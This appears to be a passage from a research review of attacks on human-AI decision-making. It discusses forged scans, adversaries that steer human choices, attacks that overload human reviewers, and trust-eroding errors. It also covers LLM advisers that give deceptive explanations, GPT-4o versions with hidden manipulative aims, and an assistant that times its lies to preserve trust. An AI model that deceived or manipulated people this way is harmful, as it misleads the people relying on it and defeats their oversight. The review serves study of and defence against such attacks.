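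These forgeries fooled radiologists too often to be suitable for measuring the added effect of the model's answer. Unwarned radiologists rejected only one of 90 added cancers, so seeing the model report cancer could have caused at most one further error. For removed cancers, they made nine correct readings, so at most nine further errors were possible. An experimenter who showed these radiologists the model's answer might find almost no effect and wrongly conclude that operators ignore an aid's wrong answers.

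Warned radiologists would make a better test because they rejected 6 of 15 added cancers, so the model's verdict could noticeably change their decisions. A radiologist who has begun to suspect that a tumour is fake might be reassured when the software marks it too, even though the same forgery misled the software. One who knows that the attack also works on software might sensibly ignore the mark. Researchers could warn every reader, show half of them the model's verdict, and ask them all for both a diagnosis and a judgement of authenticity. In *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, five radiologists have already done both with synthetic images, though as separate tasks.

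Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the one with the 15 warned readings. If the verdict raised acceptance of added cancers from 60% to 75%, detecting the change with the usual 80% power would take about 150 independent readings in each group. At ten minutes a scan, that is about 50 hours of radiologists' time, not including the authentic scans needed to measure false alarms.

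## Attacks on trust and attention, 2020 to 2025

A forged scan has to look right to the person who reads it. An attacker can avoid this problem by leaving the person's evidence unchanged and exploiting how people behave over a series of decisions. People repeat choices that have been rewarded, get tired, stop checking an adviser that is usually right, and abandon one that has made an obvious mistake. Between 2020 and 2025, a few groups of researchers worked out how an attacker might exploit these habits. Some tested their ideas on people, while others used only simulations or hypothetical scenarios.

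### Training a program to steer people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs called adversaries to steer people's choices in three simple games. An adversary needs far more practice than human players could give it, so the researchers collected records of people playing each game normally and trained a neural network to predict a player's next move from the game so far. The adversary practised against this artificial player by trial and error, keeping the tactics that earned it the most points. It then faced new human players recruited online.

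In the first game, players chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It tried to make people choose one particular square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. Someone who always chose the same square would have earned 25 cents with either one. The 157 players still chose the target 70% of the time.

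The adversary did this by assigning the other square's rewards when players were unlikely to click it. For example, if it assigns both squares' rewards only when a player has a 90% chance of clicking the target, the player will find about 22 of the target's 25 rewards and only two or three of the other square's. If the player clicks the target 70 times, about 32% of those clicks earn a reward, compared with 8% of clicks on the other square. The 90% is invented, but the researchers saw this tactic in simulations. The adversary also adapted to players' habits. Some simulated players tried the other square, found nothing and went straight back to the target, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

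The attack depended on having a good model of the victim. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. When they used this adversary against the network that imitated people, the network chose the target only 58% of the time.

The game and the records of 484 earlier players came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). The competition tested whether mathematical models of choice could steer people better than general psychological principles. Loewenstein reports in *Towards Choice Engineering* that the models were more effective.

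The second game tested attention. In each of 350 rounds, players saw one of two symbols. They had to press the space bar for the common one and do nothing for the other, which appeared in 10% of rounds. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it didn't see how the player was doing. It spread the rare symbols through the session but put more of them towards the end, when people are more likely to press the bar by mistake. The 139 people who faced this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for those who saw a random order. The groups took part at different times, so other differences between them may have contributed.

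In the third game, which was about trust, a human investor received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could pass any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount, and the trustee decided how much to return. One adversary, playing the trustee, tried to earn as much as possible from 209 investors. It repaid generously at first, then sharply reduced its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. The AI assistant in *Learning to Lie* similarly helped its team first and attacked it later.

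Another version of the trustee aimed for equal earnings and reduced the gap between the players, so the method can also serve benign purposes.

None of these games included a decision aid, but an operator also learns from experience how far to rely on one. Someone who controls when the aid fails could influence that learning while barely changing the aid's average accuracy, much as the adversary influenced players while giving both squares the same number of rewards. A real attacker would rarely have as much control as the adversary had in the first game, where it set every reward and saw every choice. The players in that game also had only cents at stake.

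*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) used the squares and trust games to test how language models make decisions when an opponent is trying to manipulate them. Researchers could in principle run the same kind of attack on a person and on the person's AI aid, although these experiments did not test the two together.

### Flooding the operator with uncertain cases

The second game resembles screening work, in which a person looks for rare problems among many ordinary cases. An attacker who can't choose the order of the cases might still be able to add more of them. Tag, van Berkel and colleagues (2022) call this kind of attack Dual Denial of Decision in *DDoD*.

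Tag and colleagues started from sponge attacks, which use inputs designed to make a model consume as much time or energy as possible. The model may still give its usual answer, but only after many more calculations. They cite an experiment by Shumailov and colleagues in which such inputs slowed the response of Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) puts the increase in energy and delay at roughly 30 times for language models whose internal workings the attacker knew. Limiting requests doesn't help, because the attacker sends no more of them than an ordinary user. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who controls a small part of a model's training can make it slow on every input.

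Tag and colleagues extended the idea from computers to people. Many systems handle the cases they are sure about and pass the rest to a person. An ordinary adversarial example pushes an input across the boundary between two answers, such as "match" and "no match". A Dual Denial of Decision attack pushes it only close to the boundary, where the model is unsure and a person has to decide. With enough of these cases, the person becomes tired, stressed and less attentive. Tag and colleagues cite research suggesting that performance declines significantly over tasks lasting 30 to 60 minutes.

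Their scenarios include stickers that make driver-assistance systems repeatedly hand control back to the driver, and keywords that make software flag too many emergency loan applications. In another, an attacker buys advertising space near an airport's automated passport gates and displays images that confuse the cameras, which sends large numbers of travellers to the officers.

A small change in the software's confidence can greatly increase the staff's workload. In an invented example, the gates process 1,000 travellers an hour and refer 5% of them to three officers, who spend three minutes on each. The officers can check 60 people an hour, which is enough for the 50 referred. If an attack makes the software unsure about another 5%, the officers receive 100 people an hour. Either the queue grows by 40 people an hour, or the officers cut each check to less than two minutes. That pressure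 on the officers would help a traveller with a morphed passport.

Other research shows that the technical half of the attack is possible. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma (2024) tested ways to change image models' confidence without changing their answers, and found that a few queries to a model were enough to distort its confidence badly. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes attacks on systems that assign each case to the model or expert likely to do best. An altered input can send a case to the wrong one, and an attacker could use this to increase a chosen expert's workload.

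There is much less evidence for the human half. Tag and colleagues ran no experiment and list the vulnerability of human-AI teams to these attacks as a question for future research. The evidence that long or heavy workloads impair attention comes from other settings. A low confidence score from the model also gives the operator a reason to be careful, which might offset some of the harm. The traffic light in Qazi and colleagues' trial suggests that such warnings can help, at least when physicians aren't overloaded.

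It's also unclear how far the attack is dual. In most of the scenarios, the attacker alters what the software receives and affects the person only by creating extra work. In the best exception, Tag and colleagues imagine a licence plate altered so that a camera is unsure of the number and the human reviewer can't read it either, so the driver escapes a fine. That would be shared-input deception, or at least shared-input confusion. They say nobody has yet verified whether an attacker can design a sponge input that influences the machine and the person at the same time. The experiments on altered photographs show that one alteration can influence both, but the effect on people was tiny, and those alterations were meant to change answers, not waste time.

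### Making people distrust a good aid

An attacker can also harm the pair by persuading the operator to ignore an aid that works well. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested which errors would do this most effectively. It is one of the few experiments in which people made a series of decisions with an aid while researchers attacked it.

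The participants identified birds in 26 photographs, choosing from nine categories such as sparrow and gull. For each photograph, they gave an answer, saw the answer of an AI model that was normally 96% accurate, and then gave a final answer. The researchers altered five of the first 16 photographs so that the model misidentified them. The last ten were unaltered and the same for everyone, and the model identified them all correctly.

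The experiment varied the timing of the attacks, meaning which photographs the researchers attacked, and the type of error the model made. For some participants, the researchers attacked five photographs chosen at random, and for others they attacked the five that people were most likely to feel sure about. To predict this, they had asked 179 other people to identify birds without help and treated widespread agreement on a photograph as a sign of confidence. The model's error was either a random wrong answer or the one least plausible according to its internal representation of the bird. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the four combinations of timing and error type and analysed the results of 225 people.

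Over the last ten photographs, people relied less on the model if the earlier attacks had targeted birds they were likely to be sure about (p = 0.031, η² = 0.021). The timing of the attacks accounted for about 2% of the variation between participants, and the difference between the timing conditions was roughly 0.3 standard deviations. In a random pair with one person from each condition, there is about a 58% chance that the person who saw the model fail on easy birds relied on it less. The difference in reported trust was marginal (p = 0.07). The type of error made no significant difference to trust or reliance.

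The result for reliance is weaker than its p-value suggests. Lu and colleagues found a significant difference on only one of their two measures of reliance, the share of final answers that matched the model's. Because the model was right about all ten birds, this was also the share of birds that people identified correctly, and someone who already knew a bird would count as relying on the model. The other measure, how often people switched to the model's answer after initially disagreeing with it, is closer to what reliance usually means. The p-value of 0.031 would also fail a standard correction for testing three outcomes, which requires a value below about 0.017. A repeat would need about 180 people in each timing condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

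All four groups saw five attacks, and no group used the model without any. The experiment can therefore compare ways of attacking, but it can't show how much the attacks reduced reliance on the model. To use invented figures, suppose people matched the model on 70% of the last ten birds after random attacks and 65% after attacks on easy birds. If people who had seen no attacks matched it on 90%, both kinds of attack would have greatly reduced reliance, and the choice of birds would have mattered much less. If they matched it on 71%, random attacks would have had almost no effect. Earlier work on people who watched an algorithm make mistakes suggests that the attacks did reduce reliance, but it can't show by how much in this experiment.

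The most likely reason for the timing effect is that people can't notice an error on a bird they don't recognise. Half of the first 16 photographs showed birds that people were usually unsure about, so random attacks would have put only two or three of the five errors on easy birds. People in the other condition may simply have noticed about twice as many errors. The experiment can't show whether each noticed error also had a larger effect.

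Lu and colleagues then designed a simulated attacker that chooses when to attack. It estimates the person's trust in the model from how often they have accepted its advice, predicts how sure they will be about the next photograph, and attacks if the expected loss of reliance outweighs the penalty for attacking. When the penalty was moderate, this strategy did better than attacking at random, attacking only when the bird was easy to identify, attacking every time or never attacking.

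The attacker was tested only on simulated people. In one set of tests, their behaviour came from a model fitted to the participants' first 16 decisions. In another, they belonged to two invented types, one sceptical of AI and one generally willing to follow it. The attacker scored points whenever a simulated person rejected the AI's advice, even if the attack had made that advice wrong and the person was right to reject it. A high score therefore means that the simulated people stopped following the AI, not necessarily that they made bad decisions.

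### An early attack and a late one

The trustee in Dezfouli's experiment gained by keeping people's trust until the end, while Lu and colleagues' attacker tried to destroy it. In their position paper *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) used a mathematical model to study when an attacker who wants to cause wrong decisions should strike.

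Each person in their model has a reliance score, and follows the AI on the next task only if the score reaches a threshold. After each task, the score changes as follows:

new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × latest rating

The rating reflects how well the AI seems to have done, and α is the weight given to the old score. For example, suppose the old score is 0.8, the threshold is 0.7, α is 0.2, and an attack causes an error that leads to a rating of 0.3. The new score is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40, which is below the threshold, so the person stops following the AI.

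The full model also includes the person's self-confidence, the risk and complexity of the task, and time pressure. The researchers chose the model's equations and did not fit them to data. Their review of earlier work reports that people become more willing to use AI when errors have serious consequences, but in their equation higher risk reduces reliance.

To compare an early attack with a late one, Fan and colleagues leave out these other factors and assume that one visible error ends the person's reliance on the AI. In an example with ten tasks, a successful attack causes a loss of 1. A person deciding alone is wrong 10% of the time, so the average loss on an ordinary task is 0.1. The AI is wrong 20% of the time without an attack, so the average loss from following it is 0.2.

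If the attack comes on the first task, the person follows the AI once, is misled, and makes the other nine decisions alone. The average loss is

(1 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.19

If it comes on the last task, the person follows the AI throughout:

(9 × 0.2 + 1) / 10 = 0.28

Each attack succeeds exactly once and adds the same 0.1 to the average loss, although the late attack seems much more effective. The whole difference of 0.09 comes from the other nine tasks, on which the person follows either their own judgement or the AI, which is less accurate. With no attack, the average loss would be 0.20. The early attack therefore leaves the person slightly better off, because it makes them stop relying on the less accurate AI.

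If the AI is more accurate than the person, the order reverses. The table repeats the calculation for an AI that is wrong 5% of the time:

| | AI wrong 20% of the time | AI wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| **Attack on the first task** | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| **Attack on the last task** | 0.28 | 0.145 |

When a person has a very good aid, an attacker should strike early so that most of the damage comes from the person's distrust of the aid, provided that the distrust lasts. Fan and colleagues assumed, as a cautious choice, that the person is more accurate than the AI, and they say that this won't always hold.

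The analysis is weak on whether distrust lasts. In the one-attack case, the person never relies on the AI again, even though it makes no further visible mistakes. But for two attacks, one at each end of the series, Fan and colleagues argue that good performance in between can restore reliance and allow the second attack to succeed. If reliance also returned after the fourth task in the one-attack case, the early attack would score (1 + 3 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.25, and would no longer leave the person better off than no attack.

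The researchers also simulated series of ten tasks with zero to ten attacks. Two attacks did the most damage, and the most damaging pair came at the beginning and end of the series. More attacks did not increase the damage, because the simulated people stopped following the AI. The simulation set α to 0.8, although the earlier analysis had assumed that a low value was more realistic. At 0.8, the example above gives a new score of 0.64 + 0.06 = 0.70, which just meets the threshold, so the person keeps following the AI after one attack. A second attack immediately after the first would lower the score to 0.62 and end reliance. The results therefore depend heavily on α, which the researchers did not measure in people.

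### How long distrust lasts in real people

The assumption that one error ends reliance looks too strong. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports an experiment in which people saw how their decisions turned out. When they followed the AI and it did worse than they would have, they trusted it less on the next task. Over the whole session, however, trust generally increased because the AI was usually accurate. The temporary loss of trust was associated with worse performance on the next task, which fits the right-hand column of the table, where people lose by abandoning a good adviser, although the analysis was exploratory.

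*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found an even smaller reaction. The researchers examined cases where a participant was at least 90% sure of an answer, the AI disagreed, and the participant hardly changed their mind. The participant presumably thought the AI had made an obvious mistake. On the next task, after adjusting for differences between people and tasks, participants moved towards the AI's recommendation by only about 0.7 percentage points less than usual. Two other measures of how much they changed their minds showed no clear effect.

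People may not react to wrong advice if they can't tell that it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then let them discuss five of the questions with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant with the good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%. When they didn't, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no reliable effect of the assistant's record.

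This fits the bird experiment. Errors seem to reduce reliance when people can recognise them, either because they already know the answer or because someone tells them. An attacker who wants to destroy trust would therefore do best to choose easy cases, and one who wants to keep misleading the operator would do best to choose hard cases whose outcome the operator won't learn for a long time. A radiologist, for example, may not find out for months that a scan showed an early cancer. In Fan and colleagues' terms, the AI's rating wouldn't fall after such an attack, so the attacker could attack repeatedly without losing the radiologist's trust.

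### What changes if the attack also deceives the person

In Fan and colleagues' simplified analysis, once the first attack has made the person stop relying on the AI, later attacks have no effect, because they can't change the person's own judgement. Ten attacks in a row therefore produce an average loss of 0.19, the same as one attack at the start.

Forged evidence would remove this limit. Suppose each attack also misleads a person working alone in 60% of cases, the rate at which added tumours misled Mirsky and colleagues' radiologists after a warning. Even if the person stops following the AI after the first task, ten attacks produce an average loss of (1 + 9 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.64. The figure could be higher, because a person who also believes the forgery won't notice the AI's mistake and so has no reason to stop following it. Distrusting the AI therefore helps against relayed deception but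 does little against shared-input deception.

Lu and colleagues didn't use forged evidence either. They added noise to the photographs that was meant to be invisible to people, so only the model received misleading information about the bird. In the four-condition design, all their participants would fall in the condition where the aid is under attack and the operator is not.

### Counting the research on people and attacks

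Fan and colleagues' count of nine papers out of 9,275 is often the first figure readers see on this subject. They took a public list of papers on adversarial examples, maintained by computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, and kept the 5,719 whose title or abstract contained at least one word from a set that included "human", "trust", "confidence" and "behavior". Software then compared each abstract with short descriptions of six topics, such as trust in AI systems and effects on decision-making. The researchers kept the papers above a chosen level of similarity and checked them by hand.

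The first filter was too loose, since "confidence" and "behavior" appear in many papers that have nothing to do with people. The similarity test therefore largely determined which papers were kept, and it could easily miss a relevant paper whose abstract used unexpected wording. Fan and colleagues don't report checking a sample of the rejected papers, so the number of relevant papers missed is unknown. They also say they used 15 keywords but list only 14, which makes the search harder to repeat.

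Their table shows no relevant papers for 2021, but they cite the study of altered mammograms, which appeared that year and tested both diagnostic software and radiologists. Carlini's list collects preprints, so it may have left out a study published in a journal.

The count is probably too low, but even if the method had missed nine relevant papers for every one it found, the total would be only 90, or about 1% of the list.

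## AI advisers that mislead through explanation and timing, 2020 to 2026

The AI model in the bird experiment named a species without giving a reason, so a participant who doubted the answer could only look at the photograph again. Language models usually explain their answers, and they can explain a wrong answer as easily as a right one. An attacker who changes the answer may therefore get an argument for it without extra effort.

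An AI adviser's explanation could in principle help the operator, because weak reasons can expose a wrong answer. The physicians in the 2025 trial read flawed ChatGPT recommendations with the reasoning attached, but no group saw the same recommendations without it. To find out whether explanations protect people or mislead them further, researchers have to vary the explanation while keeping the answer the same.

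### Explanations that hide a model's real reasons

Before chatbots were common, an explanation of an AI model usually meant a simplified summary of a model too complicated for anyone to read. Researchers judged these summaries mainly by fidelity, the share of cases in which the summary gives the same answer as the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that a summary can have high fidelity and still hide what matters most about the model.

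The trick relies on correlated features. Suppose a model labels defendants risky if they belong to a certain ethnic group, and 95% of that group, but only 5% of everyone else, live in the north of the city. A summary based only on whether defendants live in the north will match the model in 95% of cases without mentioning ethnicity. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that the match can be perfect if the two features are perfectly correlated.

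They tested this on people using a model for bail decisions, trained on records of about 32,000 defendants. They first asked 47 law students which facts the model should and shouldn't use. The students most often wanted it to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court, and to leave out race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. They also wrote three summaries of the model, each with a fidelity of 97% to 99%.

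Forty-one of the students each saw either the model itself or one of the summaries, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the student saw | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| **The model itself** | 9.1% |
| **Summary with race, gender and criminal history** | 10% |
| **Summary with none of these** | 70% |
| **Summary with criminal history only** | 88% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten people. The gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to plausibly be chance, but the gap between 70% and 88% could be due to one or two students. Most of the effect seems to have come from leaving out race and gender, while adding the facts the students wanted to see contributed less, if anything. The researchers had warned everyone that the summaries described correlations, not causes, but this evidently didn't deter them.

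In a follow-up, six more students could ask for summaries from different angles, including how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. The result is promising for interactive explanations, but the tool answered honestly, and an attacker who controlled the explanations would presumably control those answers too.

The students judged the model as a whole and never used it to decide a case. A language model can write a new argument for each case, addressed to the person deciding it.

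### What an argument adds to a wrong answer

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, compared wrong AI answers with and without a reason. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system gave its verdict and the participant could revise the rating. About half the participants saw only a label ("This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE"), and the others also saw a reason. Around half of the verdicts were wrong.

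The researchers had used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to write the reasons. They gave it a headline followed by "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", and it completed the sentence. In one false headline, Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organisation had made no such announcement, while the deceptive one included details of a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

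The effect sizes appear in a longer preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), which also covers about 600 people who judged trivia. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32 (p = 0.009). For true headlines, the preprint reports that belief fell by 1.72 points with the label and by another 0.72 with the explanation. The regression includes interaction terms, so those two figures may be differences from the effects on false headlines, in which case belief actually fell by about 1.0 and 0.4 points.

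On either reading, the verdict had a larger effect than the explanation. For false headlines, the explanation increased the effect of the wrong verdict by a little under half. The comparison also seems to be with people who received honest feedback, because everybody got a verdict on every headline. If so, some of the 0.71 must come from losing a correct verdict, a problem that also affects the physician trials.

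Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. People changed their ratings by 0.29 points more after a deceptive explanation than after an honest one when the headline was false, and by 0.40 points more when it was true. This may have little to do with the quality of the arguments, because if people were mostly right to begin with, deceptive explanations could move their ratings further. For example, someone who correctly rates a false headline 2 can move only one point down after an honest explanation but three points up after a deceptive one. The researchers also had not planned this analysis in advance.

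The result on logic is more useful for designing a defence. Some deceptive explanations are logically invalid, meaning that their claims wouldn't prove the verdict even if they were true. For example, a news network's support for a politician doesn't establish that the network plans to expand. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid, so people did notice some bad arguments. The effect was not significant for true headlines. Checking the logic also can't help when the reasoning is sound but the facts are invented.

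Neither people's trust in AI nor their score on a test of careful thinking measurably changed the effect of a deceptive explanation. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after a deceptive explanation. But they gave that rating after the AI's feedback, so a detailed explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable.

The headline results are more reliable than the trivia results. One of the preprint's examples treats as true the statement that an aircraft's black box is black, and as deceptive the correct explanation that manufacturers paint it bright orange.

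### Trust ratings without decisions

If an explanation adds persuasive force, an attacker will want to know what kind to use. In *When AI Persuades*, published in February 2026, Fan and colleagues varied explanations along four dimensions:

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | What would change the answer; the most important factors; an analogy or example; step by step; stated uncertainty; reframing; plain |
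| **Evidence** | Citations and statistics; equations or proofs; plain |
| **Style** | Flattering; empathetic; neutral |
| **Format** | Visual emphasis; plain text |

The researchers told the language model Llama 3.3 which answer to defend and which combination of options to use. The questions came from a standard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. In one example, the AI wrongly answers that the epiglottis keeps food out of the airway by moving upward, when it folds down. The explanation compares the epiglottis to a smart lid and cites a well-known physiology textbook.

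Each of the 205 participants saw 40 questions in random order. In the 10 benign cases, the AI gave the right answer with a valid explanation, and in the 30 adversarial cases, it defended a wrong answer. Participants rated their trust in the explanation from 1 to 7 and gave a reason for the rating. They never chose an answer themselves, so the study measured trust and not reliance, although Fan and colleagues call high trust in a wrong answer a successful attack.

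The main reported finding is that trust was almost the same whether the answer was wrong or right, at 4.53 and 4.59. That comparison includes only the cases in which participants said they had based their rating on the explanation. The table adds the averages for other cases (the first row combines the averages that Fan and colleagues give for subgroups):

| Cases | Trust when the AI was wrong | Trust when the AI was right |
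|---|---|---|
| **All** | 4.43 | 4.81 |
| **Participant cited the explanation** | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| **Participant cited own knowledge** | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| **Easy questions** | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| **Hard questions** | 4.73 | 4.53 |

The second row is misleading because participants gave their reasons after seeing the answer. Someone who knew that an answer was wrong would probably cite their own knowledge, which would exclude that case from the row. The remaining cases are mostly ones in which the participant had no way to tell whether the answer was wrong. Over all cases, the gap was 0.37 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation.

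That is still a poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but persuasive explanations may not be the cause. People who don't know the answer to a hard medical question will trust a wrong answer about as much as a right one, whatever explanation comes with it. Fan and colleagues had no group that saw the answers alone, so they couldn't estimate the effect of the explanations as Danry and colleagues did by showing half of their participants only a label.

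Comparing one kind of explanation with another could partly solve this problem, but the evidence is mixed. People trusted explanations with citations and statistics more than a plain rationale in nearly every subject, and they generally trusted a neutral tone more than flattery or empathy. These comparisons pool many ratings, so they are fairly credible. They suggest that an attacker would do best to imitate an expert who writes neutrally and cites evidence.

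The evidence for the ranking of complete combinations is much weaker. With the top-ranked combination (step by step, with citations, in a neutral tone and with visual emphasis), participants trusted wrong answers 0.91 points more than right ones. But there are 126 possible combinations, and the data contain only 5,659 ratings of wrong answers and 1,880 of right ones. If the ratings were spread evenly, each combination would have about 45 ratings of wrong answers and 15 of right ones, and the gap in trust between them would vary by about half a point through chance alone. Since the average gap is −0.37, we would expect the largest of 126 gaps to be close to one point even if every combination were equally persuasive.

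Participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine (by 0.34 points) and business (by 0.51), but at least a point less in mathematics, law and history. Fan and colleagues suggest that authoritative evidence suits factual subjects and that people can follow the reasoning better in the others. But history is hardly less factual than business, so the difference may depend on how much participants already knew.

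Trust fell slightly, by about 0.2 points over 40 questions. Fan and colleagues found that trust was much lower after a long run of detected attacks. However, they counted an attack as detected whenever the participant gave a rating of 3 or less, and a person who gives ten low ratings in a row is likely to give another one anyway.

### Conversations with a hidden aim

Unlike a written explanation, a chatbot can also respond to objections. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to talk with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version was instructed to help the user. The manipulative version had a hidden aim of steering the user toward harmful options, and would earn 100 points for a particular one, 50 for another and none for the best option. The third version had the same aim and a list of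 psychological tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

About half of the participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and the others considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each person worked through three hypothetical scenarios, each with one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker might be over budget, have hidden subscription costs, or be a product that probably didn't exist. The harmful responses to an emotional problem were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. Participants rated every option from 1 to 10, talked with the AI for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

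Sabour and colleagues treated the highest-rated option as the participant's choice. The table shows how often people moved to a harmful option, and how often their choice after the conversation included the best one (the second figure combines two of the study's categories):

| | Neutral AI | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases: moved to a harmful option** | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
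| **Purchases: best option chosen afterwards** | 48.4% | 14.9% | 15.8% |
| **Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option** | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| **Emotional problems: best option chosen afterwards** | 65.8% | 36.9% | 39.8% |

The differences in harmful moves correspond to a Cohen's h of 0.64 to 0.68. Cohen's h measures the gap between two percentages, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The study's abstract gives slightly different rates for purchases, 62.3% with the hidden aim and 35.8% with the neutral AI, which would reduce the gap from 33 points to about 27.

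The main tests treat each participant's three choices as independent, which they probably weren't. But even if each person's three choices counted as one, a gap of 61% to 28% between groups of about 40 would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.002).

The figure for moves to a harmful option includes people who switched from one harmful option to another, so a move doesn't always mean that the AI talked someone out of a good choice. The second row for each topic is easier to interpret. With the neutral AI, nearly half of the purchasing decisions ended with the best option, compared with about 15% with either manipulative version.

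Participants spent no real money, and people may be more careful with their own. They had also preferred the best option only slightly at the start, rating it 6.2 to 6.5 on average for purchases, compared with 5.5 to 5.9 for the option the manipulative versions promoted. After the conversation with the hidden-aim version, the best option averaged 5.8 and the promoted one 7.0. The AI reversed a mild preference between unfamiliar products, which is much easier than changing a radiologist's mind about a clear scan. However, the product descriptions contained the facts needed to choose well, so participants often went against accurate evidence they had been given.

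Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to sway people's choices, since adding a list of tactics made no significant difference. But the version without the list was also given the participant's personality scores and told to consider how to exploit them, and GPT-4o's training presumably covered flattery and urgency. The result shows that an attacker doesn't need to supply a list of tactics, but the tactics themselves may still matter.

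The version with the list fabricated information in only 3.9% of its responses about purchases. Much more often, it associated the harmful option with pleasant feelings (29.8%), drew attention away from a drawback (23.1%) or presented the drawback as a benefit (15.8%). A fact-checking tool would therefore find little to correct in most of these responses.

When the researchers asked for general impressions of the purchasing advice, 13% of participants who had talked to the hidden-aim version and 29% of those given the version with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, while nobody in the neutral group did. Most people in every group still called the AI helpful.

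### An assistant that chooses when to lie

None of these advisers had to keep the operator's trust. Danry's system was wrong about half the time and Fan's three-quarters of the time, whereas a real attacker would usually want to preserve that trust for later. Lu and colleagues had simulated an attacker who chooses when an image classifier makes errors, but only against simulated people. *Learning to Lie* tested a similar attacker in live games with 75 students.

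The students played trivia in 25 teams of three. In each of 25 rounds, they answered a question individually and then saw an AI assistant's answer, which came without any arguments. They discussed it and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, so the game measured reliance directly.

For the first ten rounds, the assistant was honest and right 75% of the time. In each of the last 15, a program decided whether it should lie. If all three players were right, the assistant also gave the right answer, because a lie would have gained little and reduced trust. When it lied, it gave the same answer as the team's most accurate player so far, provided that player was wrong, so the lie had a human player's support.

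To plan its lies, the attacker needed to predict how the team would react. One version used a cognitive model from earlier psychological research, in which average trust in the assistant is

(1 + s × right answers) / (2 + s × right answers + f × wrong answers)

Here s and f are the weights people give to successes and failures. If s is 1 and f is 3, trust after eight right answers and two wrong ones is 9/16, or 0.56. One lie lowers it to 9/19, or 0.47, and a right answer afterwards raises it only to 0.50. The attacker must decide whether the damage from a lie is worth the lost trust. The other version replaced the formula with a small neural network that had learned from earlier games how players distribute their points.

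Teams facing the learned model scored significantly less per round than they had before the attack (p < 0.01). Teams facing the cognitive model also scored less, but the drop was not significant (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attackers was significant (p < 0.05).

The second result doesn't show that the cognitive model was harmless, because only 12 teams faced it, and 13 faced the neural network. If the researchers compared each team with itself, 12 teams would give the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. The study also doesn't establish that the neural network was more effective because it predicted people better, since the two attackers pursued slightly different goals and planned different distances ahead.

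A larger problem is that no team played the last 15 rounds without an attack, so the researchers projected a baseline score for each team from its first ten rounds. This assumes that players wouldn't have improved, tired or chosen harder questions. A table of the questions chosen, whose counts add up to only 15 teams' worth of rounds, shows a similar mix of difficulty in both phases, and average accuracy rose slightly, from about 42% to 45%. Tiredness and harder questions therefore seem unlikely to explain the lower scores. If teams would have improved with practice, the projection understates the harm.

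The effect of the lies' timing is harder to judge. The teams had spent ten rounds learning to give points to an assistant that was right 75% of the time, and then its accuracy dropped. They would have lost points after any drop, even one caused by a software fault. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would need a group whose assistant gave the same number of wrong answers in randomly chosen rounds.

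The players did notice the lies, and under the learned attacker they gave steadily fewer points to the assistant's answer over the attacked rounds (p < 0.001). By then, the early lies had already hurt their results. The players also learned after every round whether the assistant had been right, whereas a radiologist might wait months to find out.

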